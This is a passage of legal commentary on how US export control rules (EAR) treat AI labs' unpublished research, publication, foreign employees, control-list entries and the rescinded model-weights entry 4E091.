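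This argument doesn't work because Note 2 only describes how results lose the exclusion. Under paragraph (a), results qualify only if they are intended for publication. In the preamble to its 2016 rule, BIS wrote that "the intention to publish is what makes research not subject to the EAR". Results that a company in the United States never meant to publish were subject to the EAR as soon as they existed.

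One could instead treat the company's confidentiality policy as an advance decision not to publish anything its staff produce, with the same outcome. The date of the policy matters only if the company used to let its researchers publish and stopped partway through a project, because the earlier results may have been outside the EAR until the policy changed. Few companies are likely to have recorded that date with export controls in mind.

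Work is harder to classify when nobody has decided whether to publish it. Researchers often wait to see whether an idea works before they consider publishing. While they are undecided, their results can qualify for the exclusion if they are free to choose whether to publish, but not if the company has reserved that choice for itself.

A company's motive for secrecy makes little difference to whether its research qualifies for the exclusion. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that heavy investment in computing may lead them to withhold details as a strategy. If a company hides its data sources on its litigators' advice, its researchers are not free to publish the list, so the list is not intended for publication, even if the company says its reason is not "proprietary" as BIS defines the term.

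### How results regain the exclusion

Under Note 1 to section 734.8(b), restricted results can qualify for the exclusion once all the restrictions have expired or been removed, even before publication. A company that lifts every restriction on a paper can then discuss the results with any foreign colleague.

It makes more sense to judge research by the restrictions in force when the company shares the results than by whether the researchers ever accepted any. BIS's definition of fundamental research covers only research whose researchers "have not accepted restrictions". Read literally, that would seem to exclude restricted work even after the restrictions are lifted, which would leave the note on lifted restrictions with no purpose. The old paragraph on corporate research, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), was clearer because it tied the exclusion to the time at which the researchers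 were free to publish.

Research under publication restrictions qualifies for the exclusion only once all of those restrictions have ended, so a paper that needs several approvals must have every one. If the reports about Google DeepMind are right, a paper there that still lacked an approval would not qualify even after its six-month embargo ended. Sharing a document with the entire staff removes no restriction, because the staff still may not show it to outsiders.

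Lifting restrictions on publication restores the exclusion only for results of fundamental research, and a recipe for a commercial model's training data may look more like industrial development. If so, a company that wanted the recipe outside the EAR would have to publish it, because allowing its staff to publish it would not be enough.

Regaining the exclusion doesn't excuse earlier disclosures. If a company showed an engineer a method in April without the required licence, it broke the rules, even if it lifts its publication restrictions in September.

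### Voluntary government review

Companies sometimes show research to the government before they publish it. In December 2026, for example, Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told two federal bodies about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The administration asked the companies to pause the work. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

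Under Note 2 to section 734.8(b), research that a lab voluntarily submits to US government review is "intended to be published" when the lab releases it consistently with the review "and any resulting controls". In 2016, BIS took this wording from a State Department proposal because commenters found it clearer than BIS's own draft.

The word "when" in the note is ambiguous. If BIS meant it as a point in time, the research qualifies only once it is released, and the note adds little, because released research is normally published anyway. If BIS meant it as a condition, a company that follows the outcome of the review intended to publish all along, and its research was outside the EAR during the review as well. The second reading gives the note more effect. But a company cannot know during the review whether it will want to comply with what the government asks for, so it would be wise to treat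 the results as subject to the EAR until the review is over.

If the NSA asks a lab to remove one attack from a paper and the lab publishes the rest, the published part meets the condition. The attack becomes a restricted result, so it is subject to the EAR. Announcing in general terms that a weakness exists does not publish the method for exploiting it. A lab that ignores the NSA's objections and publishes everything can't rely on the note, though it may still be able to rely on having published. BIS has separate rules for encryption software.

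The note does not mention requests to pause work, which are not publication reviews. A lab that agrees to hold back its existing results has accepted a restriction for national security reasons, so those results are subject to the EAR while the agreement lasts.

The reviews may not remain voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and let the agency see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes a further proposal to limit how commercial users of AI can search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. A company required to submit its findings under such rules could not use the note on voluntary review. If the government could also forbid publication, the findings would be subject to the EAR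 until the government permitted publication and the company had no restrictions of its own on it.

BIS has in the past been lenient about research that needs another agency's clearance. One of its old answers, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), concerned a scientist whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. BIS said the requirement did not make the paper subject to the EAR, although publishing without clearance might lead to penalties under other laws. Because that answer was about reporting results in a paper, it offers little support to a company that shares unpublished findings with foreign staff while it waits for clearance.

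### Secret inputs in publishable research

The exclusion applies to particular information, not whole projects, so a team may have results outside the EAR and tools subject to it, often in the same repository. Under Note 1 to section 734.8(a), the tools stay subject to the EAR even when someone releases them for fundamental research.

BIS first proposed a longer note in 2015, under which inputs such as information, equipment and software would not count as research results unless they came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters objected that this arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research, and two others seemed to find it unclear. BIS replied that it had only meant to restate the existing principle that information not intended for publication is not fundamental research, and it adopted the shorter version. The omitted exception still holds in practice because results of earlier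 fundamental research that remain free for publication are not subject to the EAR.

A lab may also want to give outside researchers material it plans to make public, such as a dataset that will accompany a paper. Under a provision BIS added in 2016, material counts as published if someone submits it to researchers conducting fundamental research, intending to make it public if it is accepted for publication. The provision does not cover a dataset that the lab will ask the researchers to keep confidential.

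Universities and national laboratories have dealt with confidential inputs for longer than AI companies have. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) directs staff to the export control office if they will use or create proprietary information, material under a nondisclosure agreement, or closed-source code. The lab's *Export Control and Research* warns that the exclusion does not cover proprietary information needed for a project. Nearly every experiment at a frontier AI lab would meet at least one of the decision tree's criteria, because researchers use the company's own code and models.

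This complicates joint work with outsiders. If a lab writes a paper with a professor in Toronto, it can send her the results they are free to publish. The training code behind the results is still subject to the EAR, and sending it to her is an export to Canada. She may need some of that code to understand the results. The lab could repeat the experiment with public data and open training code, which would take time but leave nothing secret to send. BIS warns that a lab may need a licence to transfer items subject to the EAR to a partner on the Entity List, even though it does not need one to share the fundamental research itself.

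Outside testing of models raises the same problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators may publish because they worry the findings could reveal trade secrets. If a company pays for an evaluation and can suppress the evaluator's own findings, not just the secrets the company supplied, those findings are subject to the EAR.

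### One project at three dates

In a hypothetical example, an AI company in San Francisco begins training two models in January. It plans to post the small model's weights online in October and never to release the large model's weights.

The company tells one team in writing that the team may publish everything it learns about a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The only condition is a brief patent check. The team is preparing a conference paper. The company's ordinary confidentiality policy covers the data recipe, meaning the sources of training text and their proportions. A safety researcher is studying whether the large model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a committee has to approve her paper and may refuse.

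In June the executives see how well the data recipe works and label it a trade secret. They also tell the optimiser team to leave out the settings that made the method work at large scale. In October the company publishes both papers and posts the small model's weights.

| Output | January: during the work | June: after the secrecy decision | October: after the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser paper | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR, except for the withheld settings | Outside the EAR, except for the withheld settings |
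| Secret data recipe | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |
| Safety paper awaiting approval | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Weights due for open release | Probably subject to the EAR | Probably subject to the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Weights never to be released | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |

In the project behind the optimiser paper, only the withheld settings lose the exclusion. If the team found them in April, explaining them to a Brazilian engineer in May would not be a deemed export, but explaining them to another Brazilian engineer in July would be a deemed export to Brazil. The rest of the paper stays outside the EAR even if the conference rejects the paper. If the team tested the optimiser on the secret data recipe, it can share its findings about the optimiser, but it can't treat the recipe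 as part of those findings.

The data recipe was subject to the EAR even before the company labelled it a trade secret in June, because the company had never given anyone permission to publish it. If the January promise had covered the recipe, and the recipe had otherwise qualified as fundamental research, it would have been outside the EAR until June. Posting the small model's weights in October does not publish the recipe.

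The safety paper's results are subject to the EAR from the start because the committee can refuse publication, even if it has never refused a safety paper. Universities apply a similar rule to outside sponsors. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* lists a sponsor's right to approve publication among the contract terms that rule out the exclusion. If the committee approves the whole paper in September without conditions, the results qualify for the exclusion that day. If it requires a section to be removed, that section's contents remain subject to the EAR.

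**The weights due for open release** are the hardest to classify. The company's definite plan to release them looks like an intention to publish, but the researchers aren't allowed to post the weights themselves before October, and the company could still cancel the release. Training a model for release may also be product development rather than research. If the company sends the weights to a partner in France in September, it should assume the export is subject to the EAR. Once it posts them for anyone to download, it can rely on the separate exclusion for published material.

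Nobody intends to publish the large model's weights, so they are subject to the EAR throughout. Selling access to the model would not change that, because customers receive its answers and not its weights. Some companies may end up with more such models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies thought some of their internal models might be too powerful ever to release.

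## Whether publication removes control, and whether government can stop it

A company can remove almost any of its own unclassified research from the EAR's control by publishing it. The company does not have to show that the work was fundamental research or that anyone intended to publish it from the start. The exclusion for published information depends only on whether the public can get the information, so it can cover even the data recipe for a commercial model.

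### What counts as publishing

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS gives five examples: subscriptions that anyone may buy, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at an open conference or trade show, unlimited distribution in any other form (including posting on a public website), and certain submissions for publication. BIS doesn't require peer review, a minimum number of readers or a minimum time online, so a blog post or a public code repository is enough.

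A document that its recipients must keep confidential is not published, no matter how many people have it. But BIS explained in 2016 that copyright and ordinary ownership of a physical copy do not count as restrictions on dissemination, so a company can publish a paper and keep the copyright.

"Unclassified" refers to the executive order on classified national security information. That order applies to information the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't ordinarily use it to classify research a company funded itself.

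### Drafts and submissions

BIS treats submitting material as publishing it if the author intends it to become publicly available once accepted. This covers submissions to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, in the United States or abroad, and to the organisers of open conferences. The material may be a manuscript, presentation, dataset, formula or algorithm.

BIS has long taken this position. In an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), it said that a researcher needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors. In another answer, it warned that the result would be different if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

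The warning matters at AI companies with publication committees. Suppose a researcher emails a draft to her co-author in Toronto before the committee has approved it. The rule allows for rejection by a journal, but it doesn't mention a veto by the author's employer. She may hope to publish, but it is hard to say that the company intends to while it is still deciding, so it is safer to get approval before sending the draft.

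BIS does not say whether a draft still counts as published after a journal rejects it. Its authors may then have to rely on the fundamental research exclusion.

### The loophole that BIS left open

When BIS proposed the current definition of "published" in 2015, one commenter noted that it seemed to let a company end the control on technology subject to the EAR by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site could be obscure and BIS had not said how long the material had to stay up. A third warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS made no change in response and confirmed that technology or software published in the ways section 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR.

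That year, the State Department had proposed that technical data released without government authorisation would not count as public under the ITAR. BIS received thirty comments opposing this, and replied that the comments concerned the ITAR and that its own definition had no such provision.

A lab can therefore end export controls on its unpublished research by publishing it. Suppose BIS sends a lab an is-informed letter requiring a licence to show an unreleased model's training recipe to any foreign person. If the lab posts the recipe on its website, the recipe is no longer subject to the EAR, and the lab no longer needs a licence to share it. BIS would probably contest this, since its 2016 reply did not cover companies that publish to escape a letter, but the text favours the lab. The lab would have to post the recipe itself, because it would be exporting secret material if it sent the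 recipe to a partner in France to post.

An employee can't safely remove the controls by publishing on her own. One commenter noted that the definition did not seem to address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said other laws covered such cases. It is therefore unclear whether export controls on a lab's model weights end if a thief posts them.

One objection is that the rule favours the riskier act. If a list entry covered a training method, a company would need a licence to explain it to one engineer from China, but not to post it online, where any engineer in China could read it. A government worried about China's access to the method would presumably prefer the private explanation.

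The usual reply is that controlling public knowledge is futile. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips arguably targets such a chokepoint, because it restricts the computing power needed to train and run models, whether or not the weights are public.

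Trying to control information that everyone already has is futile, which is a good reason not to do it. Futility is a weaker reason to let a company publish in the first place, since a licence requirement at that stage could still keep the information secret. A better defence of the rule is that open research has large benefits and the Constitution protects much of it. Few companies would abuse the rule by publishing a valuable training recipe to avoid applying for licences, because their competitors would get the recipe too.

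### Encryption and gun files

BIS can change the rule, and has already made two exceptions to it. Under paragraph (b) of section 734.7, published encryption software on the control list remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions. For source code that uses non-standard cryptography, the developer must tell the government where the code is posted. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is not automatically excluded.

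Under paragraph (c), a file for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online, if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains only the encryption exception. BIS added the firearms exception in January 2020.

Both exceptions apply to files that do something when loaded into a machine, and model weights are also files of that kind. BIS could quickly write a third exception for weights. Its November 2026 chip rule took effect on publication, with sixty days for comments afterwards. But BIS would have to amend the regulation, because an is-informed letter can't bring published material back within the EAR.

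### Open weights

Weights are published when a company posts them for anyone to download and pass on. The clearest case is a release under a permissive licence such as the MIT licence, which lets recipients copy and share the files.

Some releases called "open" are less clear cases of publication. A company that approves applicants one at a time, or forbids them to share the weights, has probably not published the weights as BIS uses the word. A licence that only limits what people do with a model, for example by banning its use in weapons, is easier to reconcile with the rule, because users may still pass the weights on.

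If a company downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result to itself, only the original weights are published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took the same approach when it briefly put model weights on the control list. According to its summary of the January 2025 rule, the control covered certain advanced closed-weight models. The law firm King & Spalding confirmed that the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations.

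Open weights have had similar treatment under the current administration. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt from the government's voluntary review of new frontier models. But some companies are worried enough to lobby. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, described an open letter that Nvidia organised in July against possible limits on such models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign. In December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

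Foreign releases make it harder to justify new limits. As Lawfare reported, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under an MIT licence the day after the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's models. A US export licence requirement would not have stopped that release, but it could still have mattered for an American model well ahead of anything foreign companies had released.

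### A closed model that anyone can use

Most frontier companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send the model a prompt and receive an answer. Millions of people can use such a model, which raises the question of whether the company has published it.

Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order suggested that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out", since it excludes widely disseminated software from the EAR. But Anthropic had given customers access to its models without distributing the models themselves. The essay notes in another context that a customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Someone who can use a program but can't get a copy has nothing to pass on, so the program is hard to describe as available "without restrictions upon its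 further dissemination". The subscription example doesn't help much either, because a chatbot subscriber receives the model's answers and not, as with a journal, the published information itself.

The argument would be even weaker for a model the company offers only to selected customers. The digital-rights group EFF notes that Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to a few partners.

Section 734.7 is more useful to a company as a fallback. To treat a customer's access as a release, the government has to claim that using the model reveals its technology. A company that sells access to everyone can then argue that it has published whatever its customers learn. If the government drops the claim, there is no release that needs a license. This argument would not remove controls on the weights, which no customer receives, and the government could answer that terms of service restrict what customers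 may do. But it would be awkward for the government to argue that access reveals the technology only to foreign customers.

Harvard Law Review also compares the exclusion for published information with the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using emergency sanctions powers to control "informational materials". The two have similar purposes, but Congress wrote the Berman Amendment into the sanctions statute, while the exclusion is only a regulation. BIS can therefore narrow the exclusion without Congress, subject to the Constitution.

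### Bernstein, Junger and later cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to require licences to publish. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance or make the speaker get permission first.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused him permission to share its source code or an academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed about the source code. It was troubled that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or court review. But the panel ruled narrowly and did not decide whether object code was speech.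 The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the litigation ended without a new appellate decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Commerce officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code without a licence, but required one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate code because of what it does, if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this test.

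Later decisions gave more weight to what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export controls on Defense Distributed's 3D-printable gun files while the company's lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the controls violated the First Amendment. Treating code as speech therefore allows a constitutional challenge, but the government can still win.

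### Whether weights are speech

No one can read model weights the way a programmer reads source code. In that respect weights resemble object code, whose First Amendment status the *Bernstein* panel left undecided. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a company that posts them is sharing the result of many human choices.

Writers in 2026 disagree about whether government can stop publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. EFF holds that limits on access to AI models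 raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption.

Two Lawfare essays disagree about how the First Amendment applies to language models. The Lawfare essay most favourable to the companies argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech". A law restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply, though the essay concedes that the point is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from one human to another, but it does not claim that weights have no First Amendment dimension.

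Vagle's approach is the most useful for anyone drafting a rule, because it does not depend on how courts answer the question. *Bernstein* suggests that the protections would have to include clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. BIS's present system is poorly suited to providing them. Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. An is-informed letter that took effect immediately and gave no criteria for approval would be especially hard to defend as a way of licensing publication.

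The protection also depends on what a lab wants to publish. A paper explaining a training method in English has the strongest claim, training code probably comes next, and weights have the least certain claim. A court might still block even a paper. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case only after a newspaper had published similar material.

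### Telling a foreign colleague a secret

A lab that objects to needing a licence to brief its own foreign staff has a weaker argument than Bernstein, who wanted to publish his algorithm, because the lab wants to tell only a few chosen people and stop them from telling anyone else.

Technical conversations are speech, so the First Amendment is relevant, but courts have accepted controls on private transfers of military know-how. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an aerospace company had given French firms technical data on making missile components. The Ninth Circuit upheld the licensing law after interpreting it to cover only data significantly and directly related to listed weapons. In 2012, the same court rejected a First Amendment challenge from Chi Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to export naval technology to China. A general method for training language models is much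 less directly related to weapons than the information in either case, so a lab could argue that these decisions don't justify controlling it.

Because the published exclusion leaves companies free to publish, officials can say that a deemed-export licence requirement doesn't silence anyone, because it applies only to information a company has chosen to keep secret. If BIS extended its controls to published weights, it could no longer make that argument about weights.

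The option to publish does little to help a foreign engineer whose employer wants to keep its research secret. The company can remove the licence requirement by publishing, but she can't publish the research herself because she has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the company neither publishes nor obtains a licence that the rules require, it has to keep the information from her.

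## Whether training know-how is on a control list

A company rarely needs a licence to share its unpublished training know-how with a foreign colleague. The Commerce Control List describes particular items in technical detail, and no entry covers know-how for training a large language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security would therefore normally classify a lab's unpublished data recipe as EAR99.

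Most technology entries on the control list depend on a product entry. Under the list's General Technology Note, BIS controls know-how required to develop, produce or use a listed product. Know-how for building certain chip-making machines is on the list because the machines are. Training know-how produces a model, and the list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. Unless a model or tool falls under some other entry, the know-how behind it is not tied to a listed product.

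### When EAR99 know-how still needs a licence

The country embargoes in part 746 of the EAR apply to both listed and unlisted items, but they don't all treat deemed exports the same way. The table covers only cases where the colleague is in the United States and no end-use rule, end-user rule or BIS letter applies.

| Colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Does the company need a BIS licence to share EAR99 know-how? |
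|---|---|
| China | No |
| Russia or Belarus | No |
| Syria | No |
| Iran | No, but Treasury sanctions may apply |
| Cuba | Yes, on the wording of the rule |
| North Korea | Yes, on the wording of the rule |

The rules for deemed exports can differ greatly from those for ordinary exports. For example, BIS has long required a licence to send most items to Syria, but section 746.9 expressly exempts deemed exports of unlisted technology and source code to Syrian nationals.

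For Iran, BIS requires a licence only for certain listed items. The Treasury separately prohibits a company from releasing technology to anyone if it knows, or has reason to know, that the technology is intended for Iran. Employing an Iranian engineer who works in California and keeps her employer's secrets doesn't ordinarily breach that prohibition, but her employer should check the Treasury's terms for allowing people with her type of visa to work.

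The Cuban and North Korean embargoes cover all items subject to the EAR, with exceptions that don't cover sharing training code. Neither has an exemption like the Syrian one. Since a deemed export counts as an export to the person's country, the natural reading is that a company needs a licence to share even EAR99 know-how with a Cuban or North Korean national. Few labs will employ a North Korean. Cuban applicants are more likely, but many Cubans in the United States have green cards or asylum and so are not foreign persons.

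The Entity List can matter more than nationality, because its licence requirements often extend to EAR99 items. In September 2025 BIS expanded its end-user controls to cover affiliates of certain listed organisations, broadly companies at least half owned by them, but it suspended the expansion that November. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If it ends then, a lab may need the same licence to host a researcher from an unlisted subsidiary as to host one from the listed parent.

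Part 744 also restricts EAR99 items for some end uses. A company needs a licence if it knows that its know-how will help someone make nuclear explosives, certain missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, or that a military-intelligence body in China or certain other countries will use it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. A company doesn't have such knowledge just because an engineer is a Chinese citizen, but it would if it knew that the engineer planned to pass the work to a military laboratory.

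### Chips and the meaning of "required"

Some AI labs design their own chips, and the list covers chip design much more fully than model training. Entry 3A090 covers advanced processors, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Entries 3E001 and 4E001 cover the related technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the limits for these processors mainly by "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the highest tier, 3A090.a, covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. A lower tier also begins at 1,600.

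These entries cover only "required" technology, which the EAR defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". They therefore don't cover everything a chip designer knows.

Suppose a lab designs a chip that scores 1,500, below every limit in 3A090, and then a second chip that scores 5,000. Both use the same memory controller, but the second has a new arithmetic unit that accounts for the higher score. The arithmetic unit's design is required technology for a listed chip. The memory controller's design is not, because it worked just as well in the unlisted chip. The lab's data recipe isn't required either, because it doesn't raise the chip's score, even if a training run on the second chip uses it.

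Export controls can cover knowing how to design a computer without covering knowing how to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security left "use" out of the technology entry for computers under 4A090, so a lab engineer can explain how to divide a training run among ten thousand advanced chips without releasing technology listed for those computers. Some other computer entries do cover "use", but the EAR define it as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together. A colleague who learns only how to operate the machine hasn't received everything in that definition.

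Labs may also encounter controls on chipmaking technology. *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes worldwide controls on technology for gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. A lab that designs a processor for one of the newest manufacturing processes may receive some of this technology from the manufacturer. The lab should classify that technology separately from its own training code.

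ECCN 4A004 lists "neural computers", devices that mimic the behaviour of neurons, but despite the name it does not cover ordinary neural networks. A technical note limits the term to machines distinguished by a hardware ability to adjust the weights and number of their connections, whereas an ordinary neural network is software that runs on general-purpose chips.

### Encryption and intrusion software

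Every lab uses encryption, and the technical limits in ECCN 5A002 are low enough to include almost any modern method, such as symmetric encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. BIS excludes many products from the entry, including some where encryption is incidental and uses published or commercial standards. If a lab writes its own software to encrypt stored weights, the source code may still be on the list.

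The lab would rarely need to apply for a licence to show that code to its own staff. Under licence exception ENC, US companies may share listed encryption items with foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal use, including work on new products. The main group ENC doesn't cover is nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The list also covers tools for defeating encryption (ECCN 5A004) and the technology required to develop them. The mathematical weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 could therefore lead to listed technology sooner than the companies' training know-how. A theorem about a cipher is not itself a tool, but if an engineer turns it into a program that recovers secret keys, the unpublished know-how behind the program may well be listed. The company should then check whether ENC covers the release, because the exception has special conditions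 for code-breaking products.

Intrusion software is the most difficult category for a lab that studies hacking. The EAR defines it as software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Entry 4A005 covers systems specially designed to generate, control or deliver such software, and 4D004 covers programs for the same purposes. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software itself.

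Suppose a lab trains a general coding model and finds that it can write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The lab didn't specially design the model to generate intrusion software, so it probably isn't a listed item. If it isn't, an engineer who explains its training to a foreign colleague is sharing EAR99 know-how.

Suppose the lab trains a second model solely to write exploits and deliver them to targets. If that model counts as software specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software, the training method that gave it this ability could be required technology for a listed item. This is probably the most direct way today's list could cover a training method. BIS has not published a ruling on such a model, and the lab could argue that the entry was written for conventional hacking tools.

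Even then, a licence may be unnecessary. The technology entries for intrusion software don't apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so a lab's security team can discuss a flaw with the foreign engineer who has to fix it. BIS also allows many transfers under licence exception ACE, but not to countries it classifies as terrorism sponsors or embargoed.

### ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights

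BIS published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called this entry the first export control on AI models in *The Parting Blow*. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

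The entry covered a model's learned "parameters" if training the model had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), that was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated how to count operations with a simple network of N parameters. A forward pass takes about 2N operations for each piece of training data, and the backward pass that adjusts the weights takes about 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. By that formula, training a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which language models train.

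Developers also had to count later training, such as fine-tuning. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. Without this provision, a company could have done much of the computation in one model and used its output to train a second model that stayed below the threshold.

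The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover models derived from them, unless the further training used more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The reference amount was the computation needed to match the best published model. Closed models trained with less than the reference amount were also excluded, so the threshold for controlling closed models would have risen as open models improved.

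The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS would presume denial unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen other places, including Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. BIS created one licence exception for weights, which generally covered organisations based in those nineteen places if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries.

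The regulation treated foreign employees much more generously. Its text, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the nineteen places. The exemption depended on where the company was headquartered, not on the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco-based lab could have seen the weights without a licence.

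The EAR define a permanent regular employee as someone employed for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time and only for the company, under its direction, and is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Summer interns and visiting academics would generally not have qualified. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, such as when a lab's London office shows controlled weights to an employee from a third country.

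### What the entry left out

BIS put only a model's learned values, or weights, on the control list, in entry 4E091. It didn't extend the technology entries to know-how for producing weights. A lab could have explained its architecture, training code and optimiser settings to any foreign engineer without 4E091 applying. The count of training operations used to decide whether a model was covered also excluded the collection and selection of training data.

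The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that architectures and supporting code were often either public or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights were to train. A hostile country that obtained the architectures and code would still need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS controlled separately.

The argument works better for architecture than for training methods. In the same rule, BIS partly attributed closed models' lead to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that let their developers get more capability from the same computing power. A Chinese company that already had a large stock of chips would presumably benefit from those advances. BIS did not explain why the chip controls would be enough in that case.

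Another part of the rule treated training methods as sensitive. AGORA records that the security conditions for approved data centres required operators to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security category as advanced weights. This requirement applied to operators seeking a special authorisation to receive chips, and it did not put the techniques on the control list.

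### Rescinded in May 2025 or November 2026?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, but it didn't amend the Code of Federal Regulations at that time. Some lawyers then described the rule as rescinded and others as unenforced. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, June 2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" and explained that chip controls older than the rule remained in force.

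That description was the more exact one until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its interim final rule on 19 November 2026. According to its summary, the rule "formally rescinds" the regulations, which BIS had never enforced and whose rescission it had announced in May 2025. The law firm Wiley gives the same sequence in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

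Between May 2025 and November 2026, a company that sent a covered model's weights abroad without a licence or exception arguably broke the regulation as written. It would have a strong defence, because BIS had publicly told companies it would not enforce the rule. Most labs did not have this problem with their own staff because of the employee exemption.

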